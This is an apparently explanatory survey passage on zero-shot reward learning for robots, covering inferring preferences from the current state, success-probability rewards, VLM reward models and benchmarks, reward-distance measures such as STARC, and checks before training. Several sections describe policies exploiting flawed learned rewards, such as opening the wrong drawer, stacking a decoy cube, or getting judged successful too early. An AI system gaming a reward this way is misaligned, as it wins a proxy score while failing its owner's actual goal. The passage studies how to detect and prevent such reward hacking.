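| Reach a door without breaking a vase or a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Pick apples, with a stated reward of zero | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
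| Keep a train supplied with batteries, with a reward stated only for reaching a door | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the second test, the robot that avoided all change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple test, the basket held two apples that had not been there when Alice started, so the learner inferred that she wanted apples in the basket. The learner fails the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival reveals little about her. The robot did avoid this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she would have had to walk around the vase.

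### What to keep and what to do

Inferring what Alice wants to preserve is more reliable than inferring what she wants done. Shah and colleagues varied how many steps the learner assumed Alice had been acting for. When it assumed too many, the robot still avoided the vase, because a vase that has survived for longer is even stronger evidence that Alice wants it intact. But the robot became worse at picking apples, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

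Another, more general reason is that the learner usually gives s₀ a very high reward, because it assumes that Alice ended up there by pursuing her goals. The robot's best plan is therefore often to do nothing. This keeps vases intact, but a new task requires a state that Alice has not brought about, and there are many possible reasons why she hasn't. Her room may be messy because she likes it that way or because she has been too busy to tidy it. Similarly, if nobody has ever delivered a crate to the dock, the state of the workshop contains hardly any evidence that the owner now wants one there.

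The state is therefore most useful alongside an instruction, where it can supply penalties the instruction leaves out. For "move the cup without waking anyone", sleeping people are like the unbroken vase, because earlier noise would have woken them. A learner that knows noise wakes people, and has a feature for whether they are asleep, could infer the penalty for noise that a progress reward misses.

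Adding the two rewards can still cause problems, because a robot that has inferred Alice's interest in apples may pick some instead of doing what she asked. Shah and colleagues suggested separating the task Alice was performing from the things she wanted to leave unchanged, but did not build a method for doing this.

### Simulating the past in larger environments

In all but the smallest environments, there are too many possible pasts to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead samples them by simulating backwards in time. One network predicts which action led to the current state, and another predicts the state in which the person took that action. Alternating between the two networks produces a plausible past.

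The learner then returns to the start of that past and simulates forwards, using the best policy for its current reward. It raises the weights on features that appear more often in the backward run than in the forward run, and lowers the weights on those that appear less often. If the current reward wrongly favours breaking a vase, the forward run breaks it. The backward run can't break it, because it must end with the vase intact, so the reward for broken vases falls.

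The features come from a network trained to compress states, mostly on data from random behaviour. Lindner and colleagues fix the features before inferring the reward because one state has too little information to determine both. If the features were learned together with the reward, the result might be a reward function that rewards only s₀.

They tested the method, Deep RLSP, on simulated robots, using states taken from an expert trained on the true reward. Unlike RLZero, Deep RLSP returns a reward. The table shows the true returns of agents trained on the reward it inferred from ten states. The last column is for a much simpler reward, which favours states whose features resemble the average features of those ten states.

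| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Average of the ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah, running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |

The simple reward does well at running because each state includes velocities, so a single state shows which way the cheetah is going. Simulating the past mattered more for complicated skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler methods produced nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to learn jumping properly.

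A state taken from an expert in the middle of the target task is a very short demonstration, so these experiments are few-shot. They also concern what to do rather than what to preserve. Lindner and colleagues tested side-effect avoidance only in the original grid worlds, with hand-defined features. The backward models were hard to train even for these simulated robots, and a real home would be harder still because its state reflects the actions of several people with different aims.

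### Learning from success and failure

A robot's own attempts can also supply a reward, if someone labels each one as a success or a failure. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model called eVTA₀ to estimate the probability that an attempt in progress will succeed. The model is a four-billion-parameter VLM that receives the instruction and the five most recent observations.

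The labels only cover the end of each attempt, so the model learns the earlier probabilities by bootstrapping, which means using its own later predictions as targets:

- At the last step, the target is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- At every earlier step, the target is the prediction for the next step, made by a slightly older copy of the model.

Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and target. Suppose the cart loads its crate in 60 of 100 attempts and delivers it in 45 of those 60. From the labels, the model first learns to predict a 75% chance of success once the crate is loaded. Since the crate is loaded in 60% of attempts and the rest fail, the average target at the start of an attempt is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

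Giving every frame the attempt's final label would produce the same averages with more noise. In this example, the variance of the target at the start would be 0.25 instead of about 0.14. On recordings from the LIBERO simulator, bootstrapping raised the correlation between predictions and time in successful attempts from 0.37 to 0.84.

The reward for each step is the predicted probability minus 1, so it is never positive. Without the subtraction, a robot could collect more reward by taking longer. The new reward is still not a shaping term, so the best policy under it may not be the most successful one.

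The probability also depends on the policy that made the attempts. A state from which a clumsy robot usually fails may be promising for a skilled one, so the reward becomes outdated as the robot improves. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore alternate between updating eVTA₀ on new attempts and training the policy on the updated reward. This should also limit exploitation of the reward. If the policy learns to hover near the goal because the model rates those states highly, its attempts will fail, and the next update will lower the states' ratings.

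### Gains in LIBERO and on real robots

eVTA₀ was trained on 1,600 LIBERO attempts, of which 890 succeeded. On other attempts by the same policy, it ranked successes above failures almost perfectly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.98. Robometer reached 0.85 after fine-tuning on LIBERO and only 0.03 without it. eVTA₀ had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same policy's attempts at the same tasks, but 0.03 is still a poor result for Robometer, which is meant to work in new settings.

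Wu, Wang and colleagues then used a fixed eVTA₀ to train a policy for 6,400 attempts on each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. Success rates rose by 13.8 percentage points on tasks that vary the layout, 5.6 on those that vary the object, 5.4 on those that vary the goal and 10.8 on long tasks. On the long tasks, training on the success labels alone lowered the rate by 1.4 points, and training on Robometer's reward lowered it by 13.8 points. Every run used the same random seed, so the smaller differences could be chance.

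They tested updated rewards on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm picked a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. In the other, it placed one shuttlecock on top of another.

| Training | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Reward trained once, on 100 attempts | 36 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Reward trained on 50 attempts, then updated on 50 more | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

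With reward updates, success rose by 20 points on the carrot task and 26 on the shuttlecock task. Most of the gain came when objects were in unfamiliar positions or looked different. For example, when the shuttlecock was farther away than usual, the starting policy failed all ten attempts and the final policy succeeded in seven. The evidence that updating the reward helped is weaker, because there were only six and four more successes out of 50 than with the fixed reward, and differences that small could easily be luck.

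### Someone still has to judge the outcomes

eVTA₀ doesn't need demonstrations because it never has to work out what the task is from someone's behaviour. The success labels already contain that information. If the cart takes a crate to the workbench and the owner reports whether that was right, her answer supplies on average 0.97 of the 1.85 bits that the cart is missing. In LIBERO, the simulator judges the outcome. In an ordinary workshop, a person has to do it, or someone has to build a detector that knows what success looks like.

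Like Eureka's search, eVTA₀ makes a known goal easier to learn from but doesn't infer the goal. It also misses whatever the judge overlooks. If the owner checks only that the crate has arrived, a delivery that crushed the paint tins counts as a success. Because the training attempts covered every task in each benchmark, the experiments don't show how well eVTA₀ would predict success on a task that nobody has judged.

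The method needs some successes as well. If every attempt fails, the model learns a probability of zero everywhere, and the reward is −1 at every step. Wu, Wang and colleagues avoided this by starting from policies already trained on demonstrations of the tasks (one per task in LIBERO, 20 for the carrot and 60 for the shuttlecock), so only the reward is "demonstration-free".

*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) tries to remove that dependence too. An automated teacher, guided by a language model, uses the simulator's exact record of where everything is to solve each new task at least occasionally. The robot's policy learns from those successes, then improves through reinforcement learning on success labels. This second stage is essential because imitating the synthetic demonstrations worked much less well than imitating human ones. The teacher also relies on the simulator's record, which a real workshop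 doesn't provide automatically.

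## Testing a reward that has no demonstrations behind it

The workshop's owner types "Take the crate to the loading dock" and a model returns a reward. She wants to know whether the reward is right before the cart spends days practising with it, but she has no recording of the delivery to compare it with. She can test the reward on successful videos of other tasks, on deliberately wrong instructions, on failed attempts, in simulation, and finally by training the cart. These tests are roughly in order of increasing effort, and a bad reward can pass any of them.

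### A clock passes the first check

The easiest check is whether the reward rises during videos of successful attempts, usually measured by the rank correlation between reward and time. A reward function that ignores the image and returns the frame number would score a perfect 1, so a high score shows little more than that the reward isn't noise.

Current models already score close to the maximum on correlation. *FLORA* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi K3 both reach 0.997 on the unfamiliar recordings of the Robometer benchmark. This measure doesn't show how much the two models differ at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where GPT-6 Astra gets a Kendall's τ of 0.82 and Kimi K3 gets 0.64. If there are no ties, that means they put 91% and 82% of pairs in the right order.

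The check also gives low scores to accurate rewards. Suppose the cart drops its crate halfway and picks it up again, and the reward over five frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These values fairly describe what happened, but their rank correlation with time is 0.5, half that of a reward that always rises with time. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the reward with labels that fall during mistakes.

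### One word in the instruction

The second check pairs each video with the wrong instruction, which should lower the score. A clock fails because its score doesn't depend on the instruction. TOPReward passed a test like this, but the wrong instructions came from other tasks. It is much easier to tell that a video of a drawer doesn't show someone folding a towel than to tell that it shows the wrong drawer.

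*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer on a simulated task in which a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. The owner should therefore test her reward with instructions that differ from the right one by a single word, such as "dock" and "skip".

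### RoboReward and its benchmark

The third check is whether the reward ranks failures below near-successes and near-successes below successes. It needs recordings of failures, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, published in January, made out of successes in two ways:

- **Swapping instructions.** A VLM describes a successful video, and a language model proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A robot that has put a pepper in a pot has made some progress on putting the pepper on a shelf and none on cleaning the pot.
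- **Clipping videos.** The video stops early and the instruction stays the same, so the robot has only begun or half finished the task.

Each example gets a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), and another VLM pass discards examples whose score doesn't fit the rubric. Lee and colleagues added real robot attempts from RoboArena, where people had scored them, and trained two VLMs on 45,072 examples in all. The benchmark contains another 2,831 examples, all checked by people. Their original task descriptions do not appear in the training data.

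They measured the average error of 22 models on the five-point scale. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 points if the labels were evenly spread.

| Model | Rank | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4 | 0.845 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 |
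| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 22 | 1.607 |

Removing the manufactured failures raised the smaller RoboReward model's error from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the clipped videos raised it to 1.075. On the RoboArena part of the benchmark, the error stayed at about 0.8 in every version. Real failures from one type of robot had evidently taught the model about that type but little about the others.

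Errors vary widely between settings, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on one collection of household tasks and by 1.37 on another with a different robot. The larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. The error in a user's own workshop could be near either extreme.

### Does accuracy predict learning?

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts predicts the success of robots trained with it. Using three simulated manipulation tasks, they measured the accuracy of an untrained reward model and several snapshots from its training, then trained robots with each. The correlation between accuracy and the robots' final success was 0.83. This is strong, but the snapshots came from similar models trained on the same tasks, so the result mainly shows that a half-trained reward model is worse than a finished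 one.

They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the training data. The "human" row shows the result when a person rewarded each success.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward gave the robot most of the benefit of human rewards. The robot succeeded five fewer times with RoboReward than with human rewards on the first task and two fewer times on the second, but each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be due to chance.

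A later experiment does not fit the 0.83 well. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on four Meta-World tasks with several reward models. RoboReward produced no successful policy on any task, while the Qwen model it was built from had some success without any reward training. RoboReward was trained on videos of real robots, which may explain why it failed in simulation. Still, RoboReward has the higher benchmark score of the two, so choosing a reward model by that score would have meant choosing the one that did worse on these tasks.

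### Newer scores, and how far to trust them

The leading scores on this benchmark have improved since January 2026:

| Published | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 |
| March 2026 | Robometer, retrained on RoboReward's data | 0.75 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| October 2026 | Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 |
| November 2026 | D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 |

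The GPT-6 Astra and Flora-Rewarder scores come from *FLORA*. *D&A* (2026) presents a method that separates describing a video from assessing it. GPT-6 Astra does better on its own in *FLORA* than with the D&A method in *D&A*, which suggests that the two papers used the benchmark differently. The discrepancy is even larger in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which reports an error of 1.11 for the same RoboReward model that scored 0.665 in its own paper. Differences of a tenth of a point between papers therefore mean very little.

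The benchmark itself has also been questioned. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues say large general models do well on it because it has only five possible scores and judges only the end of each video. Public benchmarks also leak into training data. *D&A* suggests that Gemini 4 Argon may have been trained on the recordings in the Robometer benchmark, because D&A improved the model's results on a new benchmark but not on that one.

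### A tiny error that loses everything

Even if the average error of a learned reward is very low and properly measured, an agent that maximises the reward can still perform badly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories and the best are worth 0.9. The learned reward is exactly right on 999 of them but gives 1 to a trajectory that is worth 0, so the average error is 0.001. The agent chooses that trajectory and gets 0 instead of 0.9.

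A test on 100 randomly chosen trajectories has a 90% chance of missing the mistake. The agent finds it because optimisation searches for the highest-scoring trajectories.

A learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret, which is the true reward lost by following it. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues for this conclusion. Suppose a bad trajectory appears in the test data with probability p, and the learned reward matches the true reward except that it scores this trajectory just above the best one. The average error is p times the size of the change, so it is tiny when p is tiny, but the regret is as large as it can be. Only test data that include every kind of bad behaviour often enough could rule this out.

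How much damage the mistake does depends on how hard the agent optimises. Robot training often includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy, π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each trajectory τ a probability of

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ)/β )

Say that 100 of the 1,000 trajectories are worth 0.9 and the rest nothing, and that the starting policy picks among them at random.

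| Penalty β | Chance of the overrated trajectory | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

Training a policy on a learned reward tends to increase the true reward at first and then reduce it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and learned rewards. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

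### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a simulator, the true reward may be known, so the user can compare it directly with the inferred one. The owner could hide the rewards of some simulated deliveries, have the model infer them from instructions, and see how close it gets. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because rescaling and shaping change a reward's values without changing the task. EPIC, from 2020, first removes shaping by subtracting averages over randomly chosen states and actions, then measures how well the two results correlate. DARD, from 2022, does something similar with the environment's real transitions.

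Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, improved on both. Their simplest recipe replaces each reward with

c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is the advantage of each action over that policy. Shaping cancels out of it, and so does moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Dividing by the overall size of c removes the scale, and the distance between the two results is the STARC distance.

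If we compare the cart's candidate rewards using Euclidean distance for the last step, a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and a distance of 2 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

| Candidate reward | Plain distance from the owner's reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the owner's | 12.7 | 0 |
| Shaped | 13.5 | 0 |
| All zero | 1.4 | 1 |
| Fines for driving left | 101 | 1.33 |
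| Pays for the shelf | 2.0 | 2 |

Plain distance puts the reward that sends the cart to the wrong end far closer to the owner's reward than the two that are equivalent to the owner's. STARC gets these right. It also puts the fines far from the owner's reward because, although both have the same best policy, they rank the other policies very differently, which matters for an agent that hasn't finished learning.

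Skalse and colleagues proved a bound on regret. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward R₁. If the learned reward R₂ likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ( max J₁ − min J₁ ) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy which the learned reward approves of will lose a lot of true reward. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance.

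A small STARC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the constant U can be large. If the 1,000 trajectories are treated as a single choice among 1,000 options, the distance between the true reward and the flawed one is only 0.12, even though the agent loses everything. The theorem still holds, but with U at least 8.6. Using the largest single entry instead of the Euclidean length gives a distance of 1.11, which is a much better warning. Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples in a continuous simulator, and they got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward when the correct answer was 0. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards but can't certify one. The distance can't be calculated or estimated for the target task itself, because its true reward is unknown.

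### When the robot finds the mistake

The last check is to train a robot with the reward and watch it. In an experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, a simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a VLM judged from video whether it had succeeded. The VLM often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

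A user who measures true success would catch that, but Luo and colleagues found another failure that this measurement misses. They trained the drawer-opening policy with different rewards and counted how often it opened the right drawer and how often it failed the task by opening the wrong one. At the start, it opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
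|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training with Robometer, policies on a physical arm succeeded in 18% of trials, up from 11%, but they also opened the wrong drawer in 24%, up from 8%. Success rose in every row of the results, so training seemed to be working by that measure.

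The ranking check hadn't revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures. In most of the others the robot achieved very little, and Robometer scored those low, which kept the overall figure high.

The formula for π implies that, when the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above that of the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore replaced useless attempts with successes and wrong-drawer failures at nearly the same rate. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common this way without scoring higher than successes.

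### A check to run before training

Because the rule uses only the starting policy's behaviour, a user can apply it before training. She runs the starting policy, has someone label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores the attempts with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with, training will probably produce more of them. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

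The prediction was right in all nine studies, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. In one study, the task was to stack a red cube with a similar decoy beside it. In one arrangement, stacks with the decoy scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks scored 0.55. Training with Robometer then raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the rule predicted no problem, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

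The check can also miss mistakes, because someone must think of a mistake before they can label it as a separate outcome. They would need to suspect, for example, that the robot might open the wrong drawer. For the cart, the other three destinations are obvious categories, but crushed paint tins are easier to forget.

In simulation, the reward can be repaired without labels. Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, re-rendered the scene and had Robometer score the new images, so a robot that had moved only the decoy seemed to have done nothing. Wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. Objects in a real workshop can't be reset this way, but policies trained with this method in simulation kept most of the benefit on the physical arm.

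### Teaching the reward what failure looks like

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) edits images from successful recordings to improve how the reward model scores situations that those recordings never contain. Some edits leave the task intact, such as a new background or a partly hidden object, and those frames keep their progress score. Others show a failure, such as an empty gripper or the wrong object, and the score changes sign, so a frame 60% of the way through the task goes from 0.6 to −0.6. The model also receives earlier frames from the attempt, because a robot that repeats an action produces nearly identical pictures at different stages.

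Xu and colleagues tested the two additions separately. The simulation column shows average success over three tasks. On the real robot, one arm had to fit a block onto pegs four times in a row, for 80 attempts in total.

| Reward model trained or run with | Simulated tasks | Real insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 72.2% | 46 of 80 |
| Earlier frames | 75.1% | 67 of 80 |
| Edited failures | 80.6% | 50 of 80 |
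| Both | 86.8% | 71 of 80 |

Failure training mattered more in simulation, and the earlier frames mattered far more for the repeated insertions. In both settings the robot also received a true success signal, and Xu and colleagues added the learned score as a shaping term. This precaution is useful because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but like eVTA₀, it requires someone or something to judge success.

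Their model still doesn't detect when an input is unfamiliar. It has learned certain kinds of failure, and it gives anything else an ordinary-looking score. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low. If an object is hidden or the instruction is vague, the model should decline to answer.

Wang and colleagues' model, REMORA, comes a little closer to representing doubt by giving a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If a picture could show either an early stage or a late one, the probabilities have two peaks, and an average would fall between them and be wrong. REMORA instead uses the peak nearest to its previous estimate. Wang and colleagues trained it on parcel handling and on scanning medicine bottles, with people marking where robots made mistakes and recovered. On the bottle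 task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained a mistake, the average error was 3.3 percentage points when using a peak and 6.0 when using the median.

REMORA's advantage over SARM, an earlier progress model, is less clear, because SARM's error on the bottles was only slightly higher, at 3.5 points, and SARM ordered the frames better. Wang and colleagues didn't train a robot with either model. REMORA also needs many annotated recordings of the task, so for a zero-shot reward it is more useful as an example of how to score mistakes than as something the owner could install.

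### Caution helps with some mistakes

When a reward may be wrong, an agent could optimise it less strongly. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, a penalty of 0.1 keeps nearly all of the benefit and removes almost all of the harm, because the mistake is rare and the agent reaches it only by optimising strongly.

Wrong-drawer failures aren't rare, and they increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point. Stopping early would have reduced them only by reducing the amount of training. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimisation slows this increase but doesn't prevent it.

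Another cautious approach is to combine several reward models and use the lowest score. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Different groups trained Robometer and RoboReward on different data, yet both models scored attempts on the wrong drawer almost exactly as high as successes. The lower of their two scores would probably have been just as misleading.

### When to ask for a demonstration

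If the reward fails a check and there is no simulator in which to repair it, the sensible next step is to ask for a demonstration. The reward is then no longer zero-shot, but spending a few minutes on a demonstration is better than having the robot practise the wrong thing.

Gumbsch and colleagues use demonstrations to test the reward and then correct it. They cut each recording into clips, with one ending at every possible frame, and a person marks which clips show a finished task. Each recording therefore provides dozens of tests for whether the VLM classifies the task as finished too early. A second VLM uses the errors to rewrite the instruction, and a new version is kept only if it performs better. The rewritten instructions describe what the objects look like and what counts as finished.

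On a task of moving a can, the VLM given the original instruction wrongly labeled 26% of the clips where the can wasn't yet in place as successes. With the revised instruction, it made no such errors on the same clips, but it missed 31% of the real successes. This trade was deliberate, with false alarms weighted 100 times as heavily as misses. If the misses are random, they reduce every policy's reward by the same proportion, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But a false alarm rewards the robot for a state where the can isn't in place, and the robot can learn to seek that state instead.

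The new instructions raised success by up to 40 percentage points on the Meta-World tasks. A real robot arm putting a lid on a pot did about as well with the new instruction as with a hand-built success test, and about 20 percentage points better than with the original instruction. These results took three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on the arm, so they don't show that one demonstration is enough. RoboCLIP, which rewards a robot for resembling a demonstration video, solved none of the four Meta-World tasks.

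How much a single demonstration helps depends on why the check failed. If the model has matched the owner's instruction to the wrong place, one delivery to the dock is enough to correct it. If the model can't distinguish a crate on the dock from one just in front of it, she will need several recordings from the camera the cart will use, since Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the rewritten instruction may not work if the view changes. If she is worried about the paint tins, a careful delivery won't help much, because it looks the same whether or not she cares about them. She would do better to record a bad delivery and label it as a failure.
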